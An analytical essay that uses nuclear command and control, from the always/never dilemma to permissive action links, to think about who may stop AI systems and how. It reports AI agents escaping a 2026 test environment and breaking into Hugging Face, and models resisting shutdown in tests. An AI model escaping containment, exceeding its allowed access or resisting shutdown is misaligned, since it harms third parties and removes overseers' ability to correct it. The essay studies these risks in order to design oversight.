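# Nuclear Command and Control as a Model for the Authority to Stop AI Systems

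## The always/never dilemma and what it means to stop an AI system

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, equipment and communications through which a state manages its nuclear weapons, deploys them and releases them for use. The weapons must always fire when the person entitled to order a strike does so, even after a surprise attack, and must never be launched or detonated without a valid order. Engineers and officers in the nuclear states have spent decades on measures that serve one demand or the other, including coded locks, rules that two people must act together, and radio links that can survive a war.

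In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed powers to shut down artificial intelligence systems in an emergency. Stop authority is the recognised power to order an AI system slowed, suspended or shut down. The stop must work when the right person orders it, and it must be impossible for anyone else to trigger. The possible failures are a missed stop, in which a system keeps running although someone should have stopped it, and a wrongful stop, in which a mistake, an impostor or an abuse of office stops a system that should have kept running. Nuclear command has long faced similar demands, so it is a natural place to look for methods, though those designed for firing weapons may not suit shutting down AI systems.

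### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the nuclear problem its usual name, the always/never dilemma, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over the US arsenal. The always requirement is that the forces carry out every valid order, under any conditions, and the never requirement is that nothing happen without one.

Scott Sagan took up the phrase a year later in *The Limits of Safety*, a history of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces, and explained what each half requires. The blogger Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Political leaders wanted the military to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, equally well whether the United States struck first or had just suffered a catastrophic attack. They also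 wanted no serious weapon accident, accidental detonation or unauthorised use, ever. Sagan concluded that the commands "have been asked to do the impossible". He judged that they had done worse than people knew, though better than anyone should have expected, and attributed the failures to limits that all organisations share.

The Department of Defense still makes both demands. Under *Nuclear Surety*, its handbook chapter on keeping weapons safe and under control, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before the enabling and arming signals arrive may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash or a fire, before the enabling signals arrive, the limit is one in a million.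 The department also distinguishes reliability, which concerns what has to work, from safety, which concerns how things fail. For example, a warhead with a dead firing circuit could be very safe but wholly unreliable.

Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, sets out Feaver's reasoning for why a state can't simply satisfy both the always and the never requirements. The always requirement means that enough weapons, and their links to the leadership, must survive an enemy's first strike. The enemy may try to destroy the weapons themselves (preemption) or the leaders and command centres that would order their use (decapitation). The never requirement rules out accidents from careless handling or faulty design, as well as unauthorised use, whether by an officer with private aims or by a field commander who thinks a nuclear shot is the only way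 to avoid defeat. An obvious way to guard against decapitation is to let more people fire without asking, but this also increases the number of people who might fire wrongly.

Alert status is the clearest example. For much of the Cold War, according to The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, American missiles stood ready to fire and armed bombers waited on the runway, ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Other bombers stayed in the air with their weapons aboard, where they were hard to destroy in a surprise attack but could crash. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports numerous accidents in that period, including bombs that crews dropped by mistake and several incidents that nearly led to a nuclear explosion. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and contaminated the area around it. The United States ended airborne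 alert the next day.

A weapon under lock and key has the opposite weakness. Storing the warhead and the missile in separate buildings makes the weapon hard for a thief or a rogue officer to use, but also hard for a loyal crew to use in the first minutes of a war. India has kept its arsenal roughly this way. Arceneaux describes nuclear components spread among civilian agencies, with the military holding only the missiles and aircraft.

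The same conflict affects warhead design. Designers can use a high explosive that is far less likely than the ordinary kind to go off in a fire or a fall, but it is heavier and takes up more room. The Department of Defense accepts that some weapons could not meet their operational requirements if they carried it.

### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver also supplied the terms for how states resolve the dilemma. Under assertive control, which favours never, political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons in their own hands. Under delegative control, which favours always, they pass it down to the commanders who hold the weapons. Arceneaux treats the two as ends of a scale and places a country on it by what an outsider might be able to observe: whether warheads are kept on their missiles or apart from them, whether technical locks block their use, and how closely standing procedures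 bind officers in a crisis.

Assertive and delegative control differ most clearly when communication with the centre is lost. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) describes an assertive force as one that fails safe, because the weapons stay inert without a message from the centre. A delegative force "fails deadly", because the people who hold the weapons can still fire them. Every control system needs a default for when no instruction arrives, and that default determines which of the two requirements is sacrificed.

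India and Pakistan are far apart on Arceneaux's scale. Indian weapons need two codes at the same time, both from civilian authorities. Pakistan can assemble and move its weapons quickly, and its officers appear physically able to release them without authorization. Pakistan has also been slow to adopt American protective technology, partly for fear that someone else could use the foreign components to disable its arsenal.

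Arceneaux's comparison of India and Pakistan contradicts Feaver's prediction that a government on stable terms with its army would feel able to delegate, while one that feared a coup would keep tight control. India, which has seen no coup attempt since independence in 1947, keeps assertive control, and Pakistan, with its history of military rule, has the looser system. Two countries are thin evidence against a general theory. The vocabulary of assertive and delegated control also fits Pakistan poorly, because it assumes civilian leaders who can choose to delegate, and soldiers were in charge for most of Pakistan's nuclear history. The comparison does suggest that those who are already strong when the weapons arrive tend to end up holding them.

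Narang's more basic objection is that a country's position on the scale changes. He argues that all nuclear states cede the ability to fire at some stage, but differ in when. British missile submarines carry everything the crew needs for a launch, so Britain has delegated that ability in peacetime. In Narang's reading, Pakistan keeps tight control of its weapons in peacetime but would loosen it early in a crisis, because it could not count on its communications for long. China would wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear attack on its own territory. Much of this is inference from strategy, since governments hide these arrangements. Still, his argument implies that a system that looks safe on an ordinary day may work quite differently in a crisis.

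### Who may give the order

A military junta could satisfy both requirements perfectly, with weapons that always fire on its order and never otherwise. Some authors therefore add a third requirement, civilian control. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers (2017) describe a "trilemma" in which leaders want weapons that are always available, never misused, and under far stricter civilian control than they ask for ordinary arms.

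The third demand can make the first two harder to reconcile. If only a civilian leader may give the order, an enemy who kills or isolates that leader may prevent the whole force from being used. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower addressed this by letting certain commanders use nuclear weapons without a fresh order if there was no time to reach him, which served the always requirement but weakened the other two demands. In general, the United States has placed the authority in a single elected person. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes presidential authority as the solution to the problem of civilian control, though a precarious one, since presidents may make concessions to military expertise.

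Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official and RAND researcher, argues in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that the decision itself should also be legitimate, rational and well informed. He observes that most of the engineering effort has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides. He would also shift the balance towards never. He thinks the United States could delay its answer to a surprise nuclear strike by many hours, which would leave time to deliberate and remove much of the case for advance permissions and hair-trigger procedures. If that is right, much of the Cold War's tilt towards always came from fear of a Soviet first strike that paralysed the command system, and a country that fears this less can be more cautious.

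### What there is to stop

A nuclear weapon is a physical object with a location and a custodian, whereas an AI system has several parts, often controlled by different parties. The central part is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. They form a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Running a model to get output is called inference, and for the largest models it takes place on specialised chips in data centres. People and other programs reach the model through accounts or an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call on another. An agent is a model connected to tools by a further layer of software, the harness, so that it can act on its own over many steps. The whole system depends on a supply of electricity.

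A stop can act at any of these points. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible stops into levels, from the physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it. An owner need not be the company that made the model. The action taken at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections among many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire site.

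A developer controls a model's weights as long as it has the only copies. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) deactivated a research prototype, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access, which is about as complete a stop as a developer can make. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, nobody can deactivate every copy.

Whoever runs the service, either the developer or a cloud company, controls inference and user access. That operator can end a session, close an account or refuse a given customer's requests. Companies also sell products for this purpose. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that one of them, Agent Kill Switch, blocks the credentials an agent needs to reach its goals.

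Even the most precise tools available for stopping an AI system can stop more than intended. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order became in effect a worldwide shutdown. A government with clear aims and a compliant company can thus still stop far more than it named, because the company has no way to stop only that part.

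Data-centre operators are mostly responsible for chips, but some proposals would build the control into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only under a valid operating licence. This is a lock on running, which lets an AI system work only while someone supplies permission. If no message arrives, the machine stops, whereas a machine with an ordinary off switch keeps running. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against determined attempts to get round them. It adds that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that every advanced chip carried the mechanism. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds controls at the data centre, including chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips.

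Cutting the power is a weaker last resort than it appears. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system quickly enough. Officials would first have to find the hardware, then deal with the site's backup supply. In two recent events, backup supplies kept data centres running after the grid connection failed.

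An order to "shut it down" is therefore incomplete. Feldgoise and colleagues list what the person giving it would have to know: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive action that would end it, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad actions at once, with more damage to bystanders. Nuclear planners also have trouble with identification, but they know which weapons are theirs.

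Experts also disagree about whether governments should require such switches at all. A group of lawyers and technologists writing for the University of Florida (2026) argue that a compulsory kill switch would not fix the problem its supporters worry about and would create new ones. They would focus instead on testing, security by design and resilience. Their warning belongs to the never side of the dilemma, because a switch that can halt an important system can itself be attacked or abused. This concern is greatest for broad switches, since closing one account harms few people even when it is a mistake. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the current proposals for leaving unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified.

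### The July 2026 incident

These questions became urgent after a routine test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, in an isolated environment with some safeguards deliberately turned off. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity that staff traced to one of these tests, and the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After another alarm on July 5, the company took a compromised internal service offline, and it resumed the tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, starting on July 8, agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol got out onto the internet to look for answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to the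 break-in and began containment on July 20, and disclosed the incident the next day. It has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI had the power to stop these agents, since it owned the models and the computers they ran on and needed no one's permission. But for about a week after the break-in, it did not know there was anything to stop. Hugging Face did know, but could only shut the intruder out of its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it could not tell which model was behind it. The political response focused mainly on authority. The German broadcaster DW linked the incident to a bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a private company to shut down a model that had escaped control. On June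 27, however, the people who could have ended the run saw an alarm and judged that the run could continue.

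## Is stopping an AI system the mirror image of launching a weapon?

There are two ways to compare controlling an AI system with controlling a nuclear weapon, and they call for opposite safeguards.

The requirements that a nuclear weapon always work when authorized and never otherwise can be applied to an AI system in two ways. The first treats the order to stop as the launch order. It must take effect whenever the right person gives it, and nothing else may stop the system, so a missed stop breaks the always requirement and a wrongful stop breaks the never requirement. The second treats permission to run as the launch order. The system should work whenever the right person allows it and never otherwise, so a wrongful stop breaks the always requirement and a missed stop breaks the never requirement.

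Agent Kill Switch, a product that blocks an agent's credentials, works like a weapon launch in that nothing stops until an operator acts. According to Axios, it comes from Salesforce's MuleSoft and lets the operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggests the reverse in an interview with Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Under his proposal, every data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute.

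| | Stopping as launching | Running as launching |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a code | The stop command (a lock on stopping) | Continued operation (a lock on running) |
| If messages no longer arrive | The system keeps running | The system stops |
| What a jammer can cause | A missed stop | A wrongful stop |
| What a thief with the code can cause | A wrongful stop | A missed stop |
| If everyone loses the code | Nobody can stop the system | Nobody can run the system |
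| What one dissenter can do under a two-person rule | Prevent a stop | Prevent the system from running |

Requiring a second signature, as nuclear safeguards do, makes a missed stop more likely if the rule applies to an order to stop an AI system, and less likely if it applies to permission to run one. Anyone who borrows the rule without choosing where to apply it may get the reverse of what they wanted. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies shared control to permission to run. It describes a "start switch" for large computing jobs that several parties control through votes and vetoes. It cites the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, as a precedent, and warns that everyone with a veto could gain enormous power over the technology.

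Engineering gives one reason to prefer a lock on running. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block any stop signal. They conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off switch. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) applies this to chips that someone has hidden, shielded and kept off the internet. Thousands of small circuits on each chip would let it work only if they had recently received a signed licence. This is a dead man's switch, like the handle that a train driver has to keep holding. Isolating the chip would block new licences, so it would stop working once its current one expired.

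Licensing also raises the risk of wrongful stops. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips for good, and a network failure would halt them until someone restored contact. Petrie's remedies include backup keys and licences that last for days. But a chip with several days left on its licence can keep running for that long after the authorities decide to stop it. With Nitzberg's one-minute signal, a deliberate stop would take a minute, but a faulty cable would also shut down every chip behind it in a minute. The always/never dilemma thus becomes a choice of how long the licence should last.

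For now this choice is mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement inside the chip as largely theoretical, whereas cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones, so most stops in the next few years will depend on someone sending an order.

### Where the likeness holds and where it breaks

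If the people in charge are confused, asleep or arguing, a nuclear weapon stays inert, but a commercial AI system that is already running keeps going. An off switch modelled on the launch order would therefore copy the nuclear procedure but reverse the effect of inaction. A lock that prevented the AI system from running without authorization would restore the nuclear default, because the system would do nothing unless someone acted.

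Unlike a nuclear strike, stopping an AI system can usually be undone, because the model's weights are still on the disk. OpenAI took a compromised service offline on July 5, 2026, and was testing again two days later. Harm that occurs in the meantime may still be permanent, as when a hospital turns patients away during an outage. Switching off a dangerous system also doesn't undo what it has already done, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that other people and systems may already have acted on its outputs. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts loss-of-control incidents first by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it may be impossible, letting the system run is the irreversible act, and is therefore a closer counterpart to launching a weapon than stopping the system is.

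A wrongful launch could kill millions of people and start a war, whereas a wrongful stop normally causes an outage, which is expensive but rarely as harmful. For the most dangerous AI systems, the catastrophic error would be failing to stop them when necessary. This is another reason to treat running an AI system, rather than stopping it, as the equivalent of launching a weapon, though the comparison depends heavily on what the system does and who relies on it.

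Both nuclear forces and AI systems have adversaries who would block a valid order and others who would act without one. Criminals who depend on a model, or a buyer of smuggled chips, would try to prevent a stop, and the AI company itself might too. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because stopping disrupts their operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Military crews have no such commercial reason to ignore an order.

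A hacker, an extortionist or a competitor could wrongfully stop an AI system, but so could an official with real authority. The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, in effect shut down two Anthropic models worldwide. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, as summarised in Small Wars Journal, argues that the order exposed enormous government power with no coherent legal standard for using it. A code lock would not stop an official from misusing such power, because the official would have a genuine code.

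Unlike a warhead, an AI system might resist the people controlling it. A system that pursues an objective might have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't finish its task once it is off, and researchers have seen some models resist shutdown in tests. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explains that this undermines a plan to wait until a system becomes dangerously capable and then switch it off, because by then the system may be able to prevent the shutdown.

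Designers therefore have to build a version of both nuclear requirements into the machine. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states them as conditions on what a robot prefers. The robot must always prefer complying with a human's shutdown order to blocking it, and must always prefer carrying on to causing a shutdown the human hasn't ordered. It must also remain good at its job while nobody is trying to stop it.

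Conitzer's own proposal gives up part of this. He would give the system the goal of being shut down, and ordinary work to do until it is capable enough to achieve that goal by itself. It would then stop without an order, but it might choose a destructive way to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that the technical remedies for shutdown resistance carry a high "safety tax", meaning that the models perform worse, and that developers need to know how serious the resistance is before they can decide whether to use those remedies.

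Unlike a warhead, an AI system can be duplicated by copying a file, so stopping it may mean stopping every copy. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot says that if an AI were used to spread a worm, a program that replicates itself from machine to machine, defenders would have to interrupt all the worm's copies at the same time, device by device. In the same article, Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales says an emergency stop is practical for a centralised system under its operator's full control, but much harder for programs with permission to act on other software and machines. Vermeer calls a local cutoff technically trivial and a global one almost impossible.

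Copying is a problem for both kinds of lock, because a stop order has to reach every copy and a lock on running works only on the chips that contain it. Petrie and colleagues accept that their mechanism could govern only the most advanced AI, since people will always have access to some unrestricted computing power. Nuclear command offers little help with a model that has spread to ordinary computers.

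### How certain to be before stopping

Whoever holds stop authority will rarely know for sure that a system is dangerous. A simple calculation shows how much evidence they need. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, M the cost of a missed stop and F the cost of a wrongful stop. Letting the system run has an expected cost of pM, because the harm occurs only if the danger is real. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the stop is a mistake only if the danger is not real. Stopping is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

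p > F / (F + M)

M is the harm that stopping a dangerous system would prevent, minus the disruption that stopping it would cause.

If a missed stop is a hundred times as harmful as a wrongful one (M = 100F), the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%. About 99 in 100 stops made exactly at this threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary, even though stopping was the right decision each time. This may be hard for the authority to explain to the businesses it has interrupted. If the two errors are equally harmful (M = F), the threshold is 50%.

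By the same formula, if a wrongful nuclear launch is a hundred times as bad as a missed one, the president should be about 99% sure before launching. Procedures designed for that much certainty would be far too slow and demanding for an AI stop with a threshold of 1%. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, borrowing from the regulation of civil nuclear plants. A similar limit on wrongful stops would be useful only alongside a limit on missed stops, because otherwise the easiest way to comply would be to build a switch that rarely works.

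Dependence on an AI system can considerably raise the threshold for stopping it. If hospitals use a model to schedule operations, or a grid operator uses it to balance supply and demand, a mistaken shutdown harms people who have nothing to do with the suspected danger. Papernot told AFP, in a report carried by RTL Today, that cutting off computing power will become harder as institutions automate more of their work, because legitimate uses will stop too, at an "enormous" cost. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that shutting down an AI integrated into power grids, communication networks and finance might not be possible without damage on the scale of civilisation. It also quotes a clause from California's SB 1047, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure before a full shutdown.

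If M starts at 100F, a tenfold increase in F raises the threshold from 1% to about 9%, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 50%. The authority would have to wait for much stronger evidence even though the system was no less dangerous. Dependence could increase M as well, since a system that runs a power grid could also damage it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, so deep dependence on a system doesn't automatically justify leaving it running.

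Preparation can reduce both F and M. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) urges organisations to plan for a shutdown of the AI tools they use. If a hospital can fall back on manual scheduling, F is lower and a stop is easier to justify. Narrow switches have the same effect, because blocking one agent is less disruptive than blocking a whole model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which lowers M.

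The rule also favours acting early. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system is confined to data centres. If it has spread across personal computers, the remaining options to investigate include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons. These would do far more damage and might miss many of the copies. If F rises tenfold while the preventable harm falls by half, a threshold that began at 1% rises to about 17%. While someone waits for more evidence, the threshold may therefore rise faster than their certainty.

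On June 27, 2026, responders saw an alarm during one of OpenAI's test runs and advised against stopping the run. A mistaken stop would presumably have only delayed some research, so even a small chance of an escape would have justified stopping. The later escape did serious but limited harm. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes models that roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four services. When F is close to zero, a stop can be justified even if M is not catastrophic.

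A company and the public can disagree about when to stop an AI system, even if they have the same evidence. Suppose a missed stop does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful one, and the company bears all the harm of a wrongful stop, through lost revenue and angry customers, but only a hundredth of the harm of a missed one. Both mistakes are then equally bad for the company, so it will wait until it is 50% sure that a stop is needed, while the public would want a stop at about 1%. This is a reason to give someone outside the company the authority to stop its systems, at least those that could do great harm to others.

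The calculation can also show which of the two kinds of lock a system needs. When a system loses contact with its controllers, the cause might be a broken cable or an AI that has cut the connection. If the probability of danger, given the loss of contact, is above the threshold, the system should stop, so it needs a lock on running. The probability could plausibly be that high for an experimental agent with powerful tools and no customers. For hospital software, a broken cable is much more likely and stopping does immediate harm, so the software should keep working until a valid stop order arrives.

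### The Off Switch research questions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of current AI development, has studied a much wider problem than stopping one AI system. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. They want governments to build it before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary, and they list questions that someone would have to answer first.

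Many of these questions concern the always requirement, or whether a halt would work at all. Could a US president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow do so, with what legal powers, and with what influence over other countries? Which parts of the switch would take a long time to build? How widely could AI capabilities spread before a halt became infeasible? If officials had to shut off a data centre, would they have several independent ways to do it?

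Barnett and Scher also ask how to protect the off switch from illegitimate use, including by power grabs, unauthorised authorities and human hackers. They raise the possibility that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, could use the switch to shut off other AI systems, whereas nuclear locks have never had to guard against other weapons.

Both demands arise in their questions about who should control the switch, what the chain of command should be, and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. They don't propose a number for that balance, but they suggest several levels of intervention so that a government could respond to a limited threat without halting everything. They admit that a coordinated Off Switch could serve authoritarian ends, and propose multilateral enforcement to reduce the risk.

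For anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger, M is so large that almost any evidence would justify a stop. If M is a million times F, the threshold is about one in a million, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that arguments from shutdown resistance to existential risk need substantial further assumptions and evidence. The threshold can't resolve that dispute and is more useful for incidents whose possible damage people can at least roughly estimate.

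### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) finds the differences more significant than the similarities because tens of firms and countries develop AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the analogy leads people to expect the international community to control more than it can. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

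For stop authority, the most damaging objection is that the nuclear comparison may make a routine safety measure too difficult to use. Feldgoise and colleagues trace kill switches to industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when they detect hazardous conditions, without an authenticated order from a head of state. Engineers accept some unnecessary stops because an explosion would be much worse. If most AI stops also do little harm and can be reversed, then secret codes, multiple signatures and a single supreme authority would mainly cause missed stops. The image of one button also suggests central control that doesn't exist. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, described a kill switch to Hall as a set of actions to stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, which only work if a company has decided on its policies beforehand.

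*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) answers the general criticism after reviewing 43 works that draw on nuclear history. It finds that many of these works don't depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear technology. They use nuclear concepts to describe AI more precisely, or nuclear failures as warnings, and it is useful even to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Much of the criticism also concerns preventing the spread of AI, where the number of developers is a major obstacle. That number is less of an obstacle when deciding who may order one company to stop one system.

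The industrial comparison is probably better for narrow stops in ordinary operation, where a monitoring tool or an engineer on duty should be able to halt an agent without asking anyone. It is less helpful when a stop can shut down a service that millions of people use. Refinery shutdown systems deal mainly with accidents, such as a stuck valve or a rise in pressure. A broad AI switch would also attract people who want to forge a stop order or block a real one. Nuclear forces have had to plan for both since the Cold War.

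## Permissive action links and whether a code lock would work for AI

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone, even someone who has the weapon, from arming it without the right code. The United States developed PALs in the early 1960s for weapons it had stationed in Europe. The exact designs are still secret, though the general principles are better known. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, pieced together what he could from open publications and concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

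### How the lock works

A nuclear weapon can't detonate unless electrical energy reaches its detonators. Bellovin's best guess is that a permissive action link (PAL) interrupts that supply inside the weapon and restores it only when it receives the right code. He draws from this a general rule for computer security, that a lock should block the one path every use must take. The code also has to be kept outside the lock, or a thief could learn it by taking the lock apart.

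According to *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), the combination locks on early weapons allowed unlimited attempts. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so a patient thief would eventually find the right one. Later PALs permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. A thief with five guesses has a one in 2,000 chance of finding a four-digit code and a one in 200 billion chance of finding a twelve-digit code.

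A thief might also try to remove or bypass the lock, so the designers put it deep inside the weapon and made sure that any such attempt would ruin the weapon. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes their goal as a weapon that someone with the device itself, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory should still be unable to detonate without the code.

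The right code isn't enough to set off a nuclear weapon. Anderson describes an American rule that requires authorization, environment and intent, and the permissive action link (PAL) deals only with authorization. The weapon's sensors must also detect the expected conditions, such as weightlessness for a missile warhead, and the officer in command must give an unambiguous signal to use it. A president carries separate codes, which prove the president's identity and don't unlock a weapon.

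Managing the codes was itself a large problem. Technicians who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn its code, so the weapons couldn't all share one. But the president had to be able to release many weapons at once. As strategy changed in the 1960s and 1970s, he also had to be able to release selected groups, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany. The command system therefore had to turn one presidential release into many separate codes, without letting anyone work backwards from a single weapon's code to the master code.

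### American bombs on allied runways

In the 1950s, the United States feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe and placed nuclear weapons there with its own and allied forces. By law only the president could authorise their use, but little prevented an ally from taking one. Anderson's chapter describes an inspection in Germany and Turkey, where inspectors found aircraft ready to take off with usable nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At the German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, and Harold Agnew, a nuclear weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

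Members of Congress were also worried about the Jupiter missiles in Italy, which nobody could launch without a US officer's key. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) quotes Congressman Chet Holifield, who told a closed session in February 1961 that the Italians only had to hit the officer with a blackjack to get his key. The Archive also reports that President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way.

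Kennedy ordered the locks on June 6, 1962, through the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually called NSAM 160. It committed the government to buying them for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether US or allied forces held it. Anderson puts the number at 7,000. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, though Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis.

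Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims for a lock in an attached memo. It could stop a single mentally disturbed person, meet the legal and political requirements of US control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. The equipment couldn't fully protect a seized weapon until engineers found a way to make the weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

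Historians of the PAL disagree about which of these fears mattered most. Bellovin and Elliott say the original purpose was to control allies. Anderson thinks this was how the government justified the policy to Congress, and that the danger of a rogue American officer was at the top of Wiesner's list. The disturbed individual does come first in the memo, but Wiesner arranged the aims by technical difficulty, so their order is weak evidence of his priorities. But Kennedy also decided to lock American-held weapons, which suggests that he wasn't thinking only of allies.

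The armed forces opposed the locks. Bellovin attributes this to resentment at the idea that American troops couldn't be trusted, and to fear that a lock would make the weapons less reliable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, which is the always/never dilemma. Wiesner replied that the mechanism was too simple to make the weapons inherently less reliable. He accepted that a weapon would not work if its code failed to arrive from headquarters, but thought headquarters could send a code wherever it could send an order to fire.

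Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the combination. If the US officer guarding the weapon held it, the weapon would be as ready as it had been without a lock. This flexibility made the plan easier for commanders to accept, but it also meant the same lock could provide strong protection or very little, depending on who knew the combination. According to Bellovin, the generals finally accepted the locks because they could then move battlefield weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

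In March 1963, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* put the programme ahead of almost everything else. Wiesner had expected installation in Europe to finish by August 1964, but replacing the early equipment took much longer. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no protection in 1974, and Anderson says about half of the US warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks two decades after development began.

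The codes grew from four digits to six and then twelve. Twelve is about the limit, because the weapons laboratories found that soldiers couldn't use longer codes in battlefield conditions. Newer PALs also accept separate codes for arming different groups of weapons, for testing them and for changing the code. In Elliott's 2005 survey, bombs for fighter aircraft had the most advanced type, Category F, while those for the long-range B-2 bomber had the older Category D. The fighter bombs included those at bases in Europe, where the original fears had arisen.

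### Weapons and countries without PALs

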